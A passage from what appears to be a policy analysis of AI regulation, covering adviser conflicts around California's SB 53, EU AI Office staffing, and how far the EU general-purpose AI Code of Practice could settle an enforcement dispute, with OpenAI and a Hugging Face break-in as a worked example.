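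AI companies and the state also draw on the same small pool of experts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) gives California detailed advice on implementing SB 53. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the state emergency office that receives incident reports. These moves don't show that anyone's advice was biased, but a regulator that relies on outside guidance should ask the people who wrote it to disclose such moves, and should have staff who can judge the guidance for themselves.

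The EU may not have enough of those staff. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three advocacy groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

### Could the Code decide a case?

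Parts of the Code are precise enough to settle a dispute, but the parts about how safe a model must be are mostly not.

| What the Code asks for | What would settle whether a company did it |
|---|---|
| Unredacted framework to the AI Office within five business days | The dates |
| At least one defined level of risk that the model hasn't reached | The framework and the model's test results |
| "At least state-of-the-art" evaluations | Experts on what other evaluators could do at the time |
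| A safety margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" | Experts on a risk that nobody can measure well |

A company can also fill in every part of a framework without reaching the state of the art. The evaluator METR (2025) published a template with example language for companies preparing a framework under EU law, but states that it does not believe the template is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. An official who checked only that a framework had the right headings would miss such shortcomings.

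The Hugging Face break-in shows how the Code might work in practice. OpenAI signed the Code, which requires a company to reassess its framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined the framework or the company's adherence to it. One example in the Code is a serious incident or near miss that suggests a model's risks are unacceptable. The Commission would have a fairly simple complaint if OpenAI had done no reassessment after July 2026, but if OpenAI had done one, the Commission would have to argue that it wasn't "appropriate".

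The Code also covers a model's development before release. Even if the AI Act's research exemption applies to OpenAI's hacking tests, the company has promised to manage risks at that stage. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act. If OpenAI broke its promise during exempt research, it might lose little more than the Commission's trust.

The Commission is gradually making the vaguer parts more specific. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of the one commitment, out of ten, that covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The analysis includes a detailed checklist for the measure it describes as most in need of clarification. An official could use the checklist to find out whether a company had put anyone in charge of a risk, but it would still take an expert to decide whether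 that person had accepted too much of it.
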